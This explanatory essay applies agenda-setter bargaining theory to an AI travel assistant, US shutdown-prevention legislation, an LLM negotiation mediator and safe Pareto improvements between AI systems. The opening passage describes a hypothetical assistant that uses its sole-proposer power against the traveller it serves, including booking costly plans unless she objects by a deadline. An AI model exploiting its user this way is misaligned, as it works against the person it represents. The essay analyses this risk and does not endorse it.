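Unlike the voters in the basic model, the traveller can usually ask for another plan. This protects her if the assistant treats her objection as an instruction. It helps much less if the next plan reflects the same tastes as the first, because a sole proposer that knows her limit loses nothing by having to offer again when they are bargaining on a single scale such as price. She may also be unable to tell whether a plan is good, like the treasurer with the roofing bids.

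The assistant would have even more power if it booked the trip unless she objected by a deadline. Its plan would then be the reversion point. If she objected, she would still have to plan the trip herself, so she would accept a $700 plan, or a slightly more expensive one if objecting took effort. If she missed the message, the plan would go ahead at any price within the assistant's spending limit.

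## Rules that limit the setter's advantage

The traveller's assistant is powerful because refusing its plan leaves her with something worse. Whoever writes the rules can improve what happens after a refusal or give someone else a chance to propose. Either change helps the responders but can also make agreement harder to reach.

In the residents' association, the median member wants a budget of $50,000 and the manager wants $90,000. With a reversion of zero, the manager can get his full $90,000, and he can misjudge the median member by a wide margin and still get a budget passed. With a reversion of $40,000, he can get at most $60,000, and a proposal of $65,000 fails. Compared with a harsh reversion, a mild one protects the responders from terms that favor the setter, but it makes agreement less likely and can keep in place an arrangement that most of them want to change.

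The trade-off also appears when two parties can each block a change. Suppose one party wants to spend $40 billion on a programme and the other wants $80 billion, and each considers a dollar above its target as bad as a dollar below it. The table shows the result of a single final offer, in billions of dollars.

| If the proposal fails | The party that wants 40 proposes | The party that wants 80 proposes |
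|---|---|---|
| Spending stops | 40 | 80 |
| Last year's 60 continues | 60 | 60 |
| Last year's 40 continues | 40 | 40 |
| Last year's 30 continues | 40 | 50 |

Whoever proposes gets its favourite budget if spending stops without a deal, but who proposes matters much less if last year's budget continues. Under that second rule, though, a budget of 60 stays at 60 even if neither party likes it, and at 40 the thriftier party has no reason to negotiate.

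### Automatic funding in the US budget

When the US Congress hasn't passed a budget in time, it often avoids a shutdown with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that extends funding at existing levels. An automatic continuing resolution would do the same without a vote.

The *Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* is a US Senate bill from 15 Republicans and six Democrats, led by James Lankford and Maggie Hassan. It would fund any programme without a new budget at its previous rate, in successive 14-day periods, until Congress acts. Meanwhile, members of Congress, their staff and the White House budget office could not spend public money on most official travel. Neither chamber could adjourn for more than 23 hours or take up much besides spending bills, unless two-thirds of its members agreed.

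The bill is meant to avoid the trade-off by making the reversion mild for the public and unpleasant for the negotiators. In *Lankford, Hassan Team Up to End Government Shutdowns and Hold Congress Accountable* (2026), a statement from his office, Senator Lankford describes this as shifting the pressure from the American people to the people they elected. Supporters also dislike the deadline's effect on legislation. According to a statement in *What They Are Saying*, also from Lankford's office, the threat of a shutdown makes members vote for bills they had no chance to read or amend. The setter model supports this complaint, since a last vote before a deadline strengthens the setter.

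Opponents fear that Congress would stop passing budgets. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, called automatic extensions "permission never to finish the process at all", according to Roll Call's *Appropriators ponder alternatives to annual shutdown threats* (2026). The memo *Lankford-Hassan Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026) explains why Patty Murray, her counterpart in the Senate, also opposes the bill. Members who want a smaller government could block any increase and let the old funding continue, like the thriftier party in the table when last year's budget was 40. Democrats would lose one of their few ways to make the Trump administration negotiate, and the president could oppose any spending bill he disliked without risking a shutdown.

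The bill's details partly support the worry about the president. The limits on travel and adjournment apply to Congress and the budget office but not to him. They lift for Congress once it has sent him bills to fund the whole government, but they return if he vetoes one. But the Senate couldn't take up most of his nominations in the meantime. After 30 days it could consider only those for cabinet-level posts and the Supreme Court.

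Old funding levels also get worse with time. Shalanda Young, a former White House budget director, told the House committee that agencies can't make big decisions under a stopgap. The army and navy can't start long-term purchases of new equipment, and states may have to wait for grants that help poor households with heating. Oregon's safety net for schools also weakened over time, because last year's levy bought less as costs rose.

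Congress already extends old funding repeatedly, but each extension needs a vote, which gives members a chance to bargain. In August 2026, the Senate voted 90–6 for a stopgap lasting until December 11. Roll Call's *Funding patch passes Senate to head off fall shutdown* (2026) reports that Democrats kept $1 billion for new battleships out of the bill and closed a loophole that would have let the administration move more money to the Border Patrol. The bill also blocked, until the same date, a rule requiring senior political appointees to approve federal grants. The administration got several of its own requests, including faster funding for other navy ships.

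With automatic funding, either side could have refused these extras and kept the existing budget. It's hard to say how much the deadline helped the Democrats, though. One Republican senator said the White House budget director accepted the delay to the grants rule because the rule wouldn't be ready before December anyway.

Automatic funding did not become law in 2026. *Senate Rejects GOP Proposal to Permanently Prevent Shutdowns* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the Senate blocked a Republican version by 37 votes to 61 in September 2025. Lankford and Hassan's bill has been on the Senate calendar since June 1. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested extending funding to March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. The date is part of the bargaining because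 each deadline is a chance to make demands.

Even a harsh reversion doesn't guarantee a deal, because each side may expect the other to give in, as with an ultimatum between states. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline* reports three government shutdowns since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

### Changing who may propose

Another approach is to keep the same reversion point but end the manager's monopoly on proposals. The table compares four rules for the association, assuming that everyone knows what the five members want. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

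| Rule | Reversion of 0 | Reversion of 40 | Reversion of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager proposes | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| A member drawn at random makes the only proposal | 20 to 90, average 53 | 40 to 60, average 50 | 30 to 70, average 51 |
| The manager proposes and members can amend | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Any member can make a rival proposal | 50 | 50 | 50 |

**Random choice and rotation.** Choosing the proposer at random removes the lasting bias towards a high budget, because members who want less are as likely to propose as those who want more. But the member drawn still sets the agenda for that year. If the reversion is zero, the budget could be anywhere from $20,000 to $90,000, depending on who is drawn. Random choice works better with a mild reversion, since a reversion of $40,000 keeps the budget between $40,000 and $60,000.

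If the proposer is chosen at random, budgets may swing from year to year, which makes planning difficult, and the member chosen may know much less about the building than the manager does. Rotation gives everyone a turn to propose, but people can plan around a known order, and whoever proposes last before a deadline may stall until the deadline is near.

**Amendments.** If members can amend the manager's $90,000 proposal, they change it to $50,000, so he can no longer force them to choose between a high budget and a bad reversion. But he still decides whether to propose anything. If the reversion is $70,000, he proposes nothing, because he knows members would cut any proposal to $50,000.

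Amendments also take time, which gives power to anyone who can cause a delay. In August, Senators Ted Budd and Pete Ricketts refused to help speed up the stopgap unless the Senate voted on their amendment to remove a provision on hemp products. They lost the vote, 61–32, but the dispute had held up the timetable for days. When a group is dividing money, the amendments may never end.

**Rival proposals.** If any member can put a figure on the ballot, the manager can't keep $50,000 off the ballot by declining to propose it. The reversion then no longer affects the outcome, so the last row of the table is the same in every column.

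This depends on how easy it is to make a rival proposal. Suppose the reversion is zero, members may put one rival figure on the ballot, and a member finds the work of proposing it as bad as a budget $6,000 further from her ideal. The manager can then get $53,000. The lowest budget that a member who wants less could put in its place is $47,000, because the median member would reject anything lower, and the gain of $6,000 would only just make up for the work. The manager may get more than $53,000 if each member waits for another to propose the rival figure.

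When there is money to divide, rival proposals can keep defeating one another without end, just as amendments can. Rival proposals also give responders more to evaluate, and the shopping assistants in Magentic Marketplace made worse choices when they had more options.

**A vote on responders' requests.** In Fuad Ali's three-party games, the setter usually passed over another party's request for a plan that would have helped everyone. A rule could require the setter to put the requested plan to a vote as well as its own. Since the agents approved every plan that helped all three groups, this rule would probably have produced many more deals, but nobody has tested it.

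The rule removes the setter's power to keep a popular plan off the ballot and gives some of it to the party making the request. In the game described earlier, the requesting group preferred the plan it had asked for, P1, while the setter's best compromise was P4. Both plans gave every group more than the fallback, and each group had a veto.

Suppose the setter proposes P4 and the rule brings P1 to a vote afterwards. The requesting party can reject P4 and wait for P1, which the setter will accept because it is better than the fallback. If P1 comes first, the setter can reject it and wait for P4. The party whose plan comes last has the advantage, so the rule has to specify the order. With many responders, the rule also has to limit the number of requests, or the votes could go on for a very long time.

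A group can also keep the setter as the sole proposer but require a menu of proposals or a random selection. Either rule helps mainly when preferences or proposals are hard to judge.

### A signed deal as the fallback

Improving the fallback may be simpler than regulating proposals, but whoever chooses the new fallback may not know what the median member wants. Using last year's budget is easy, but it becomes outdated. Raising it with inflation keeps existing services running, including those no longer needed.

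Other measures improve only one party's fallback. For example, a buyer can keep a second supplier available, or a traveller can let her assistant search several sites. This helps a party whose consent the setter needs, but under majority rule the setter may instead choose a partner who will accept less. A contract with an option that nobody can renegotiate can protect a seller who has to invest before the price is set.

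Two negotiators can also create the fallback themselves by signing a deal and then looking for a better one. If they don't find one that both prefer, the first deal stands. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested it by having pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. One played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. After reaching a deal, each person had a private three-minute chat with an AI mediator based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Yang and Nyarko call the mediator an information fiduciary, meaning a third party that both sides can trust with secrets. It had the original deal and a transcript of the negotiation, but it learned a person's confidential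 instructions only if that person shared them. It then drafted one revised deal, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

Of the 75 pairs, 65 (87%) adopted the revision. In nine pairs only one person accepted it, and in one pair neither did. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 drafts and fell in the other two. The mediator mainly added terms that the negotiators had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. All the drafts contained such terms, compared with 12 of the original deals. People who used the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a control group that kept its original deals.

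The default protects both sides because neither can lose what it has already gained. Suppose the buyer needs the domain for a product launch in two weeks. Before they agree on a price, she should hide the deadline, because the seller could charge her more. Once the price is agreed, she can mention the launch and ask for a quick transfer. If the seller demands too much for the faster transfer, she can keep the original deal. The seller can also admit that he wants to finish quickly.

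Other evidence suggests that people do share more information once the price is fixed. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best. Suppliers who had already won the contract recommended that location 94% of the time, compared with 42% for bidders who had to decide what to recommend before the auction.

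The mediator still has an agenda setter's power over the improvements. Suppose a quick transfer is worth $1,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $100. Adding it to the deal and raising the price by any amount from $100 to $1,000 leaves neither of them worse off. The mediator can give the $900 gain to either side or split it, and each side can only accept the mediator's draft or keep the original deal. The buyer also has some reason to understate how much she values speed, because the mediator might otherwise raise the price further. In the experiment, the price hardly ever changed, so the mediator used its discretion mainly in choosing which terms to add.

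This would matter more if a company that earned money from sellers also ran the mediator. The company could direct most of the gains to sellers, and buyers might still accept because they would lose nothing. Yang and Nyarko mention a similar objection to information fiduciaries in general, that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They think the objection is weaker here because their mediator serves both the buyer and the seller in a single sale and doesn't make money from either person's information.

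The procedure also can't repair a bad first deal. A buyer who agreed to pay far too much starts from that price, and the seller can refuse any reduction. Negotiators who know that a mediator will help later might bargain harder over the first price. The people who used the mediator knew this, but the study wasn't designed to measure its effect on the first deal.

The 87% adoption rate shows that the revisions were acceptable, but not how much they were worth, because the study didn't assign a value to each term. Participants had also been told that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". The control group had no similar conversation after the negotiation, so part of the increase in satisfaction may come from the extra attention.

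The default alone is probably not enough. In an earlier study of negotiation software, 163 pairs had deals that could have been better for both sides. Only 52 entered the stage for improving them, and 21 succeeded. Those pairs could also keep their first deal, but they had to negotiate any change themselves. The new mediator did the drafting, and the parties only had to chat briefly and make a decision.

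### Less costly conflict

A safe Pareto improvement applies a similar idea to bargaining that may end in conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, defines it as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents commit to the change in advance.

Two AI systems can promise in advance to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose A and B negotiate over a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would do 10 worth of damage to each side, so fighting is worth 40 to each. If both have committed to demanding 60, they can't agree and will fight. If they have also promised to let a simulation decide who gets the territory, each can expect 50 instead of 40. The promise has no effect if their demands are compatible.

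Both sides must trust the simulation, and the loser must give up the territory without a fight. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in which a lottery replaces the war. It assumes that both sides already agree on the odds.

The two sides also have to keep bargaining as if failure still meant war, even though a simulation would now replace it. Suppose A can make a single final offer. A keeps 60 and offers B 40, which is what B could expect from fighting. If B treated the simulation as its new fallback, it would refuse anything below 50, and A would lose its advantage and have no reason to promise anything. So B has to go on accepting 40, even though the simulation is worth 50 to it. A safe Pareto improvement of this kind reduces the damage when talks fail, but by design it doesn't change the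 setter's share.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons why agents might not adopt one, even though it would benefit them all. The most direct reason is that making conflict less destructive can encourage higher demands. Suppose A doesn't know whether B will insist on half the territory or settle for 40. If failure means a real war, demanding 60 instead of 50 is worthwhile only if the chance that B insists is below 50%. If failure means a simulation worth 50, A loses nothing by demanding 60, so it always does. If B would have settled for 40, it may then get 40 instead of 50.

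B could protect itself by joining only if A would have made the same demand without B's participation. But B would then have to verify what A would have demanded in that case, which never occurs. Even this may not be enough, because an AI that expects conflicts to do little damage could set high demands from the start, whoever it deals with.

B might also refuse to take part and demand more from A if it notices that A tries to soften conflicts. A can discourage this by offering the simulation only to agents that don't raise their demands. This works if B expects A to look closely at B's behaviour, but less well if the two judge each other by crude signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

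They may also want different improvements. A side with a stronger army would prefer a realistic simulation, while a weaker one would prefer a coin toss. Both may be better than war, but if each side insists on its own choice, they are back to the original problem. A mediator could choose for them, but would then have the same discretion as the mediator in the domain sales.

DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can overcome these problems under certain conditions. Each agent then has its own reason to accept an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. Suppose a war over the territory would leave each side with a net loss of 50. A side that gives in gets nothing, so the result guarantees each side at least zero instead of −50. In the milder war above, where fighting was worth 40 to each side, the guarantee adds nothing. The proof also requires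 that both sides commit independently and can verify each other's strategies, for example by reading each other's source code.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects, though not with certainty, that advanced AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements by default. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even when given plenty of background material. It worries most that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. For example, an AI that has irrevocably committed to fight whenever the other side refuses its demand can't later agree to let a simulation decide the outcome instead.
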